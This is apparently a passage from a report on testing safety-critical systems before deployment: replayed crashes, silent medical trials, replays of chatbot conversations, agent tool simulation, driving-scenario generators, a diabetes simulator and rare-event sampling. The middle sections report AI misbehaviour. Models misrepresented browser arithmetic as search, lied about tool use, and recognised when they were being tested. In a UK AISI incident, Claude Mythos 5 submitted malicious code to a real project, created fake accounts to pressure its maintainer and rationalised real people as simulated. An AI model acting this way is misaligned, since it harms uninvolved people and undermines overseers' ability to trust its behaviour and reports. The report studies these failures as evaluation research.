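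None of this shows that 17 mph was too fast. Finding out would require starting the replay before the car reached the parked SUV and comparing its speed with what careful drivers choose on that street at that time of day. That comparison could come from recordings of other drivers passing the school, but not from the recording of this event alone. NHTSA opened the case as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of its process for safety defects. It can close such a case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which may lead to a recall.

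### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals can run a similar comparison without reconstructing anything. In a silent trial, an AI makes predictions about real patients as their data arrive, but their doctors do not see the predictions. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. Wrong predictions cannot harm anyone, and the trial tests the AI on the hospital's actual data, including missing values and format changes.

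In 2022, Kwong and colleagues reported a silent trial of a model they had developed to predict from ultrasound images which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, had a blockage. They measured its accuracy as the chance that it would give a higher risk score to a randomly chosen infant with a blockage than to one without. A perfect model would get 1 and random guessing 0.5. The model's accuracy was 0.90 during development but 0.50 in the silent trial.

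The researchers found that the patients' ages, the proportions of left and right blockages, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. Showing doctors the original model's predictions in a trial could have put infants at risk. More testing on the development data might never have revealed the problem.

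A silent trial is limited because patients still get the care that their doctors chose. An AI might predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a patient whose doctor already suspects an infection and gives antibiotics. If the patient stays well, the record may count a correct warning as a false alarm. The trial also cannot show how doctors would respond to the AI. They might ignore a correct warning, or stop looking for a disease because the AI had not predicted it. Studying their responses requires a trial in which doctors see the predictions.

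Silent trials also give little evidence about rare conditions, just as road mileage gives little about rare hazards. A trial with 5,000 patients would include only about five with a condition that affects one in 1,000.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI has applied the same idea to chatbots, under the name of deployment simulation. Before it releases a model, it has the model continue real conversations that users had with an earlier one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

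1. They take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations, after removing information that could identify the users. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI was not yet tracking.
4. AI graders check each reply for the known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of how common it will be after release.
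5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the result with the forecast.

The last step gives this method a big advantage over crash reconstruction, because OpenAI finds out within weeks how accurate its forecasts were. Nobody can rerun the fatal crashes in Chandler to check whether Waymo's software would have avoided them.

Replacing only one reply also avoids much of the difficulty with other people's behaviour, because the user never responds to the new reply. However, the replay misses any harm that develops over several exchanges. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more than one turn did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

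The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered four GPT-5-series models. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about the use of tools. They used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers, outside developers and conversations with attached files. Misbehaviour rates may differ in the excluded traffic.

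### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual safety tests include challenging prompts, which are real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well these prompts and deployment simulation predicted whether a fault would become more or less common with the next model. When the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92 percent of cases and the challenging prompts in 54 percent.

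Those percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation predicted 12 correctly and the prompts 7. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model had produced any in response to those prompts, so they predicted no change each time. When the researchers included smaller changes, the simulation still did better but by a much smaller margin, with 20 of 27 correct against the prompts' 16.

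A simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. GPT-5.4 was the only model whose forecasts the researchers fixed before looking at the outcomes. For that model, deployment simulation was more accurate than the simpler forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse.

Williams and colleagues point out that most rates changed little between the two models, which makes "no change" a good guess. The simulation was closer than that guess for eight of the 11 rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5. This is encouraging because developers most need warning of large changes. But they do not know before release which rates will change a lot, so they cannot choose to trust the simulation only in those cases.

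The forecasts give a rough idea of the true rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies would typically mean a true rate of around 7 or 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of about 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess.

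To find out where such errors came from, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The users and the model were the same as in the real conversations, so any error had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. Calculator hacking, for example, depends on a browser, and the simulation did not reproduce the real system well enough. Differences between the old and new conversations mattered less. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

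This is encouraging for replay, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. However, all four models belonged to one series and offered users broadly similar capabilities. The result may not hold for a model with a major new one, because people would use that model in new ways.

### Agents and their tools

Recordings of AI agents are harder to replay, because one task can involve hundreds of commands that depend on files, websites and other programs. If the new agent gives a different command from the old one, the recording contains no response to it. Letting the new agent act on the real systems would produce a response, but could cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast.

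OpenAI's solution is to have another AI model invent the responses. OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 recorded tasks from agents that its staff used for programming. The simulating model was given the original recording, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past commands and responses, and read-only access to some online services. A separate model acted as a judge and tried to tell real recordings from simulated ones. When the simulating model had none of this help, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. With all of it, the rate rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce.

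The judge was an AI model, GPT-5.4, so an agent might still detect differences that the judge missed. OpenAI has kept using the approach with a later model, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast based on its staff's programming tasks.

### Replays that look like real use

Models often recognise that they are being tested, which can change how they behave. A replayed conversation contains few signs of a test, because a real user wrote it. To measure whether GPT-5.2 suspected a test, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model to classify conversations as real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected its values were being tested or was thinking about how its overseers would judge it.

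| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of its values | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

On all of these measures the replays were close to real use and very far from the tests for scheming, in which researchers look for signs that a model is secretly pursuing its own aims. Good behaviour in a replay is therefore less likely to result from the model recognising a test. But the replays seem ordinary because they contain few of the dangerous opportunities that tests for scheming try to imitate, and it is not clear that anyone could add such opportunities without making the conversations look like tests again.

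### Misconduct too rare to appear

The only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of from this period is calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers found that an automated audit of conversations from deployment simulation would have revealed it before release. However, they ran the audit in retrospect, and calculator hacking was fairly common.

For GPT-5.4 they calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for an audit to find it reliably. They assumed that the audit finds anything that occurs at least 10 times in the roughly 700,000 replies examined. They allowed for up to 10 new kinds of misbehaviour and wanted at most a 5 percent chance of missing any, which leaves 0.5 percent for each. This gives a threshold of 0.00286 percent, or about one reply in 35,000. Misbehaviour at that rate would occur 20 times in the sample on average, with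 a 0.5 percent chance of occurring fewer than 10 times.

The audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kinds of misbehaviour above this threshold, but a chatbot that wrote a billion replies a day could misbehave in a new way 28,000 times a day and still fall just below it. For known kinds of misbehaviour, which the graders look for directly, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than once in 200,000 messages.

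Catastrophic conduct could be far rarer than that. If a model did something disastrous once every 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million would have less than a 10 percent chance of containing an example. A larger sample would help, but the number of conversations needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the event. A later section covers methods for rare events, which are meant to reduce this number by concentrating on the conversations where failure is most likely.

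A larger sample would not help if the old conversations never offered the dangerous opportunity. Like an accident record, deployment simulation measures exposure to a hazard multiplied by the probability of failure given that exposure. The exposure is the old model's, so the method misses dangers that arise only from the new model's abilities. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend other methods for such risks.

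Outsiders can also use the method, though less accurately. The researchers repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9 percent of the time. Independent researchers can therefore roughly check for common faults, in a field where most of the detailed evidence comes from the companies. But conversations from 2023 are even less likely to contain the opportunities that a new agent will have.

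### Replaying an incident

If a model has already taken a dangerous opportunity, a replay can begin from that moment. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave several models a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and in 10 of the 122 runs an agent acted against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off for the test.

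In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. This caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). In its reasoning, the model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. AISI's researchers wanted to know whether this false belief explained the attack.

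In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used the summaries that a model writes for itself during a long task, when the full history no longer fits in its working memory. They edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and let the model continue from there. An AI simulator answered the model's commands, so nothing reached the real internet.

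The researchers varied how much the summary revealed about the maintainer. They added as many as 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They also asked the model directly whether an attack was allowed and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds, but it continued the attack just as often as before. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 runs, counting runs where it prepared an attack as well as those where it carried one out. The false belief therefore cannot fully explain why it continued.

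An explicit instruction made much more difference. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. This suggests that its behavior depended more on its instructions than on whether somebody would get hurt. The instruction was still not reliable, since with so few runs the upper bound on the failure rate is about 28 percent.

Most of the other models in these replays also attacked in some situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. For some of them, this gap between answers and actions nearly disappeared when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real instead of whether anyone would be harmed. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, was the only model in the main comparison that never continued the attack.

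Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave poor reasons for thinking he or she was not, such as a file in the project showing that its owner used AI coding tools. All the clearly invalid reasons they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They did not have details of the training, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

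An unusual strength of these replays is that they reproduced dangerous behaviour Mythos 5 had already shown when the danger was real. In most tests of such behaviour, nobody knows whether the model would do the same in a real situation. However, the original summary had described real people as simulated, and the researchers replaced this with neutral wording in every version. The replays also began when the model was about to attack, so they measure how often it would go ahead from that point, not how often it would reach it.

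The researchers used 100 new simulated exercises to see how common such attacks might be more generally. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs, compared with 0.3 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Opus 5.5. When Mythos 5 did not go that far, it mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. The newer models more often cited harm or the limits of the task, but they also suspected much more often that their values were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

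## Computer-generated scenarios and virtual patients

Replay works only for recorded events, and there may be few or no recordings of the worst hazards. Engineers can generate thousands of scenarios without endangering anyone, and can change one detail at a time, such as how fast a child runs. The linking assumption is that the system would behave the same way if the scenario arose in the world, so the quality of the evidence is limited by the quality of the model that generated the scenario.

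Developers of driverless cars rely heavily on computer-generated scenarios, and medical researchers have used virtual patients in place of animals. AI companies similarly use one model to simulate a user of another (covered in a later section).

### Making a scene that nobody recorded

One way to make a new scene is to edit a recording of a real drive. *OmniSCS* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that separates a recording into a background and a 3D model of each vehicle. An engineer can then move, turn or add vehicles, and the program produces the camera images the car would have received. If the recording shows a vehicle only from far away, the program substitutes the closest match from a library of 440 vehicles. If the engineer moves a parked truck, the program fills in whatever the truck was hiding.

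OmniSCS updates the images as the software under test steers, so the software can react to the edited scene and then receive images that reflect its actions. In one test, a driving program failed to detect an unusual truck and planned a wrong path around it. However, OmniSCS mainly handles rigid objects and does not yet represent pedestrians and cyclists well, so it would be a poor way to test how a car responds when a child runs into the road.

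Engineers can also keep the setting unchanged and steer the other road users towards a conflict, or have a learned model generate the whole scenario, including the sensor data.

### The Waymo World Model

A world model is an AI model that predicts how a scene will develop and how it will respond to actions taken in it. In February 2026, Waymo introduced one for testing its cars, adapted from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data, which are distance measurements from a car's laser sensors.

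The videos enable the model to generate things that Waymo's fleet has never encountered. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. Another simulation starts with a recording of a real event and continues with generated camera and lidar data while the software evades a vehicle going the wrong way.

Engineers can control three things:

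- **The car's actions.** They can have the car drive on where it originally gave way, and the model generates what the sensors would then have detected. Methods that only reconstruct a recorded scene break down when the car strays far from its original route, because the recording lacks those views.
- **The layout.** They can place other road users, change how they behave, and alter the roads and traffic signals.
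- **The description.** With a written prompt they can change the weather or the time of day, or create a whole scene.

The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into the data that a Waymo car's sensors would have produced in the same place. Waymo considers this the most realistic option because the scene comes from real footage.

The announcement shows how much the model can produce, but gives no figures for how closely its output matches real sensor data or how well Waymo's software performed. The model presumably extrapolated the elephant's lidar data from videos of elephants and lidar recordings of other things. The data may be accurate, but looking realistic to a person is weak evidence of accuracy. Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, point out that better-looking simulations do not necessarily lead to safer driving.

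### Scenes that are dangerous but possible

A generator that imitates ordinary traffic rarely produces dangerous situations. If its designers reward it for causing collisions, it may learn to make other cars swerve into the tested car when no driver could escape, and testers can learn nothing about the software from such a crash.

In *SaFeR*, Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this with two constraints. Every half second, a model trained on real traffic ranks nearly 4,000 combinations of acceleration and turning by how likely a human driver would be to choose them, and the generator considers only the top 20. From these it picks the one that brings the other vehicle closest to the tested car, but avoids any that would make a crash inevitable. A second model, trained on 300,000 simulated encounters, estimates whether a perfect driver could still escape.

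The researchers tested each generator on 1,000 recorded scenes. They first kept the tested car on its recorded path to see how often the generator caused a collision. They then let a driving program control the car to see how often the program could avoid one.

| Generator | Collisions on the recorded path | Scenes the driving program survived |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT, an earlier method | 91.5% | 32.4% |
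| SaFeR without the feasibility constraint | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |

The constraint therefore removed a few collisions and made far more of the scenes survivable. But the last column comes from a single driving program, and a better driver might have survived some of the scenes in which that program crashed. SaFeR also learned what was survivable partly from encounters in which the same program drove, which may have favoured SaFeR.

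Feasibility constraints can also exclude scenes that matter. SaFeR assesses whether a crash is avoidable given the car's current position and speed. Like Waymo's analysis of the Santa Monica collision, it does not account for whether the car should have slowed down earlier. The constraint would therefore steer the generator away from a scene in which a child steps out too close for a speeding car to avoid hitting them.

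In *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the driverless-vehicle company Waabi trained a model to turn ordinary traffic scenes into ones where drivers cut in, brake hard or do something similar. The model learned from about 500 recordings of real drivers doing this and about 10,000 simulated examples, without being rewarded for collisions. It produced near misses, in which the car came within three seconds of a collision, in 45.8 percent of test scenes, compared with 30.2 percent for an older method that steers vehicles towards a crash.

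Under the older method, 7.0 percent of road users also collided, compared with 1.6 percent under the new one. The real recordings contained no collisions, so the lower figure is more realistic. The test set had only about 100 scenes, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. In a separate comparison, a model trained on a roughly even mixture of real and simulated examples produced more near misses than one trained on either kind alone.

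The starting positions of road users can also make a driving scenario dangerous. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the tested car never moves in 20 percent of the recordings in a widely used Waymo dataset, and 30 percent begin with nobody within 10 metres of it. Their generator adds one vehicle and chooses its starting point and destination, and ordinary driving programs then control all the traffic. The researchers rejected scenes in which the added vehicle hit the tested car within the first second. On average, the tested car came within three seconds of a collision in 5.64 percent of the generated scenes, compared with 1.26 percent of scenes that began from recordings.

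### A virtual population with diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An "artificial pancreas" measures their glucose with a sensor and uses a control program to adjust an insulin pump. If the program gives too much insulin, the patient's glucose can fall low enough to cause a seizure or coma. Developers would normally test a new program on animals before trying it on people.

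In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for those animal tests. It contains 300 virtual patients, with equal numbers of adults, adolescents and children. Each patient is a set of values in a system of equations, such as how fast the stomach empties and how strongly the body responds to insulin. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev et al., 2009) describes how the simulator also imitates the errors of real glucose sensors and the way real pumps deliver insulin. According to UVA Health, the FDA allowed human trials of an artificial pancreas based on simulations alone, which cut development from several years to six months.

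A researcher chooses when and how much the virtual patients eat, and which sensor and pump they use. The researcher can then test situations that could badly hurt real patients, such as skipping a meal for which the pump has already given insulin, or a sensor reading too high.

The developers based the virtual patients on data from adults without diabetes. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that reliable data on how people vary existed only for this group. To represent adults with type 1 diabetes, the developers kept that variation and changed the averages, for example by raising the amount of glucose that the liver releases. They then changed the averages again to create adolescents and children.

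*A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (Resalat et al., 2019) reports that the 2008 version of the simulator underestimated low blood glucose. This error is dangerous because a program that gave too much insulin would look safer than it was. In 2013 the developers revised the equations so that insulin has a stronger effect once glucose is low.

The developers checked the revision against data from 32 patients in whom researchers had deliberately lowered glucose to 50 milligrams per decilitre. They fitted a simplified model to the readings from before glucose fell to 60 and used it to predict the later ones. The predictions were too low, which the developers had expected because the simplified model left out the body's defences against low glucose. But this was a weak test, because a model that exaggerated the effect of insulin would also have predicted values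 that were too low.

The simulator also leaves out several things that could matter:

- **Time of day.** In the 2008 and 2013 versions, the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner, according to the review *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. The FDA had accepted both versions only for simulations of a single meal, so a missed lunch in the middle of a normal day was outside their valid range. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, extended the range to a full day, and the new version reproduced the daily variation in glucose seen in clinical data.
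- **Exercise.** Physical activity can lower glucose sharply, but the simulator did not include it, as *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes.
- **Unusual patients.** The 2013 version discards virtual patients with the most unusual 5 percent of combinations of characteristics. This removes people who could not exist, but perhaps also some who do exist and are hard to treat.

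### When to trust a simulator

The most direct way to check a simulator is to recreate real cases and see whether the system behaves as it did in reality. For a driving simulator, this means checking how the software responds to the generated images. Dong and colleagues ran the same object detector on scenes in which different programs had turned vehicles by 90 degrees. It scored 46.3 out of 100 for accuracy on images from OmniSCS and 15.7 on images from an older program. An engineer using only the older program might have blamed the detector for errors caused by poor images. Overestimating the detector is more dangerous. If a generated child were easier to detect than a real one, the software would look safer than it is.

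A sensitivity analysis tests whether a conclusion changes when an uncertain assumption is changed. In tests by Wu and colleagues, one driving program crashed in 0.7 percent of simulations when the simulated drivers around it were cautious and in 3.8 percent when they were aggressive, although both sets of simulations began from recorded scenes. Neither figure can be treated as a crash rate for real roads unless we know how aggressive real drivers are. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reports that popular traffic simulators typically use simple rules or recorded paths for other drivers, which miss much of the variation in how people drive.

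A simulator needs more checking the more a decision relies on it and the worse a mistake would be. The FDA let the diabetes simulator replace animal tests, but trials in people still followed, with doctors present who could intervene. Approving an artificial pancreas for home use on simulations alone would require much stronger evidence. Engineers who use a simulator only to look for possible faults need much less evidence, because they can investigate each one before acting on it.

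There is little real data for checking a simulator in the situations where the simulator would be most useful. Waymo can compare generated rain with real rain, but it has little or nothing to compare with a generated tornado. In the diabetes study, researchers stopped lowering glucose at 50 because going much further would have put the patients in danger. Adding more virtual patients would not help, because any mistake in the equations would affect all of them.

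Researchers can still check parts of a rare event separately, such as how tyres grip a flooded road or how a laser reflects off animal skin. They can also withhold the rarest recorded events while building the simulator, then see how well it predicts them. If its predictions get worse as events get rarer, they will probably be even worse for events that nobody has recorded.

### Many individually rare surprises

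Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks surprises may be too varied for developers to find and fix one at a time. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that their distribution could have a "heavy tail", with so many kinds of rare event that together they pose a serious risk, even though each kind contributes almost nothing.

Suppose a fleet drives 271.3 million miles, as Waymo's had by June, and its engineers permanently fix each kind of surprise after encountering it once.

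| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind arises | Once per 10 million miles | Once per 10 billion miles |
| How often any surprise arises | Once per 100,000 miles | Once per 100,000 miles |
| Surprises the fleet meets | About 2,700 | About 2,700 |
| Reduction in future surprises | Nearly 100% | 2.7% |

Both fleets meet surprises equally often, but when there are many kinds of surprise, almost every one is new, and fixing it prevents almost no later ones. Halving the rate of surprises would then take about 7 billion miles. Koopman adds in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that retraining a car's software on a surprise does not always fix it, so the real problem could be harder still.

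Koopman supports his view with examples rather than a measured distribution, so the weight of the tail remains uncertain. Waymo's record provides some evidence about the total risk from surprises, because a fleet facing a heavy tail would keep encountering them, even if it never met a particular rare hazard. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes therefore suggests that surprises have not added much risk where it operates, at least with remote staff available to help the cars. Other places may have different surprises, and the record provides little evidence about a surprise that could kill many people at once.

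*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) criticises industry safety standards for concentrating on hazards that have already been identified. Koopman wants cars to detect unfamiliar situations so that they can reduce the risk and ask a person for help. He considers this hard because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in those situations.

Computer generation could produce surprising situations faster than driving does. It is most promising for new combinations of familiar things. Koopman's example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign, who may be a pedestrian leaning on it or a construction worker holding up traffic. A generator might produce both versions without anyone having planned them. Gong and colleagues' model, for instance, automatically selects which vehicle will cause trouble and how. Koopman expects generated training data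 to help with some such combinations, but probably not to be sufficient.

Hazards that nobody has imagined are harder to simulate. Waymo's fleet had never encountered an elephant, but elephants appear in many videos, and somebody thought of simulating one on the road. A generator could produce an unforeseen hazard by chance, but the test would also have to detect the harm. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down because something seemed odd. The dog was straining against a cable leash that he could not see. A simulator that did not model the leash would let the car drive between the person and the dog and record a pass.

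The diabetes simulator is more limited because it can produce only what its equations describe. If the equations leave out exercise, no virtual patient will have dangerously low glucose after exercise, however many patients a researcher simulates.

### What failures and passes mean

Software has a weakness if it fails in a generated scene that could really happen and the failure does not come from an error in the simulation. Engineers can often confirm the weakness on a test track. They can establish that it exists without knowing how common the scene is, but they need that information to judge how much the weakness matters.

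Suppose a car fails in 10 of 500 generated scenes with wrong-way drivers, or 2 percent, and these scenes are typical of real encounters. If the car meets a wrong-way driver once per 100,000 miles, it will fail about once per 5 million miles. If it meets one only once per billion miles, the same simulation results imply about one failure per 50 billion miles.

A perfect score has the same limitation. If the car passes 1,000 scenes chosen at random from a generator's output, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent for its failure rate in that generator's scenes. This bound is weak evidence of safety on the road if the generator's mixture of scenes differs from real traffic, and designers can change the mixture drastically. When Cui and colleagues let SaFeR choose from the 20 most likely moves instead of the 10 most likely, the collision rate on the recorded path rose from 20.3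 to 76.1 percent.

A car may also pass because the scenes were designed to defeat different software. Wu and colleagues found that their generator mainly learned the weaknesses of the driving program it trained against, and what it learned did not transfer to programs it had not trained against. An updated car could therefore pass every scene that defeated the previous version and still have new weaknesses.

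## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to observe

A scenario generator can produce as many scenes as a tester can afford to run, but running them at random is a slow way to measure a rare failure. If a system fails with probability *p* and the tester runs *n* independent simulations, about *np* of them will end in failure. The relative error of the estimate, meaning its standard deviation as a share of the true value, is

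$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

A relative error of 10 percent therefore requires about 100 failures. If the system fails once in a million scenes, the tester needs about 100 million simulations. At ten seconds each, they would take one computer 32 years. A tester who ran only a million would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no failures.

Engineers and physicists have long used two shortcuts, importance sampling and splitting. Both concentrate simulations on situations where failure is more likely, then adjust the estimate to account for this. They can vastly reduce the number of simulations needed, but they can also give an estimate that is far too low without any sign of error.

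### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws dangerous scenes more often than they really occur and gives each one a smaller weight to compensate. Let *P(x)* be the real probability of scene *x*, and *Q(x)* the probability with which the tester draws it. The estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\, f(x_i), \qquad w(x)=\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where *f* is 1 if the system fails in the scene and 0 if it does not. A scene that the tester draws 500 times too often counts for a five-hundredth as much. The estimate is right on average because *Q* cancels:

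$$\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x) = p$$

This works only if *Q* gives some probability to every scene in which the system can fail.

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a car hits a child who runs into the road. In one scene in 1,000, the child appears less than 10 metres ahead. The car hits 1 percent of these children and none who appear farther away, so the true probability of a collision is one in 100,000. In 10,000 random scenes, the child would appear that close only about ten times, and there would probably be no collision.

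If the tester instead makes half of the 10,000 scenes close ones, each close scene has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. About 50 of them end in a collision. The estimated probability of a collision is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in 100,000, with a relative error of about 14 percent. Random sampling would need 5 million simulations to be as precise.

The ideal *Q* would draw only failures, each in proportion to how often it happens. Every weight would then equal *p*, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing *p*, so testers try to approximate it.

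### A precise estimate of the wrong number

Suppose the car has a second fault, which the tester does not know about. In one scene in 10,000, the child is farther away but low sun blinds the car's cameras, and the car hits the child 90 percent of the time. This raises the true probability from 1 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000.

If half of the 10,000 scenes are close and the other half are drawn at random from the rest, there is a 61 percent chance that none has low sun. In that case, the estimate is still about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true value, and its apparent relative error is still 14 percent. If the tester raises the share of close scenes to 99 percent, the apparent error falls to 10 percent, but the chance that no scene has low sun rises to 99 percent.

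The method is still right on average, because rare, huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates. In the second design, a single low-sun collision would have a weight of about 100 and raise the estimate to about one in 100. Being right on average does not help a tester who runs the study once, because a single run will usually give an underestimate.

Testers often check how evenly the weight is spread over the failures they have drawn, because an estimate that depends on one or two heavy draws is unreliable. This check cannot detect a kind of failure they never drew. Continuing to draw many scenes at random is a better protection. With 100,000 scenes, half of them random, the chance of missing the low sun would be under 1 percent. But random draws give little protection against unknown faults too rare to turn up in them, and such faults are the reason for using importance sampling.

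### Splitting

Splitting avoids having to choose *Q*. The tester breaks the rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities:

$$p = P(A_1)\times P(A_2 \mid A_1)\times \dots \times P(A_6 \mid A_5)$$

For a collision, the steps could be ever smaller distances between the car and the child. The tester runs a first batch of random scenes, keeps the tenth in which the car came closest to the child, and notes the largest distance among them. The tester then copies these scenes and changes the copies slightly at random, rejecting any change that takes the car back outside that distance. The closest tenth of this new batch sets the next distance. If a tenth of the scenes in the batch produced by the fifth round end in a collision, the estimated probability is 0.1 to the power of six, or one in a million.

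With *n* independent draws per step, the squared relative error of each step is 0.9/(0.1*n*), or 9/*n*, and the sum over six steps is about 54/*n*. Reaching a relative error of 10 percent therefore takes 5,400 draws per step, or 32,400 in total. Plain sampling needs 100 million, about 3,000 times as many.

In practice the draws are not independent, because the copies resemble the scenes they came from. If each draw provides only a fifth as much information as an independent one, the relative error at 5,400 draws per step is 22 percent, and getting it back to 10 percent takes 27,000 draws per step. A worse problem is that the estimate may cover only one kind of accident if nearly all the scenes in the last batch descend from a few in the first.

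The choice of steps matters even more, because the formula assumes that every failure passes through all of them. If the tester defines the steps by the distance to the vehicle in front, but the car also fails by not noticing children at the kerb, the first round will discard most of the scenes in which it would have hit a child. The steps must also be small enough. If the last step has a probability of one in 10,000, a batch of 5,400 has a 58 percent chance of containing no failure, in which case the tester will report a failure probability of zero.

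### Dense reinforcement learning for driverless cars

In the best-known use of importance sampling on driverless cars, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, University of Michigan, 2023) trained the vehicles around the tested car to create dangerous situations for it. The study used recordings of ordinary driving to estimate how often real drivers make each manoeuvre. If a driver normally cuts in at one opportunity in 10,000 and the simulation raises this to one in ten, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash.

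The surrounding vehicles learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gets rewards for good results. This is very slow when almost nothing happens. According to Mcity, the university's test centre for driverless vehicles, the team removed the long stretches of data in which everyone behaves as expected and kept the moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light. The word "dense" refers to the remaining data.

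Feng and colleagues reported that their method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster without biasing the result. If a car had 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, the human rate in the IIHS data, measuring that rate to within 10 percent by plain simulation would take about 4.5 billion simulated miles. The claimed speed-up would reduce that to between 45,000 and 4.5 million miles.

The group later built the method into a proposed test that an outside body could run on any driverless car. Liu, Yan and colleagues applied it to Autoware, an open-source driving program, in simulated city traffic (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025). They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. In a separate test of 14 standard situations, Autoware passed six according to the paper's abstract and eight according to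 its introduction.

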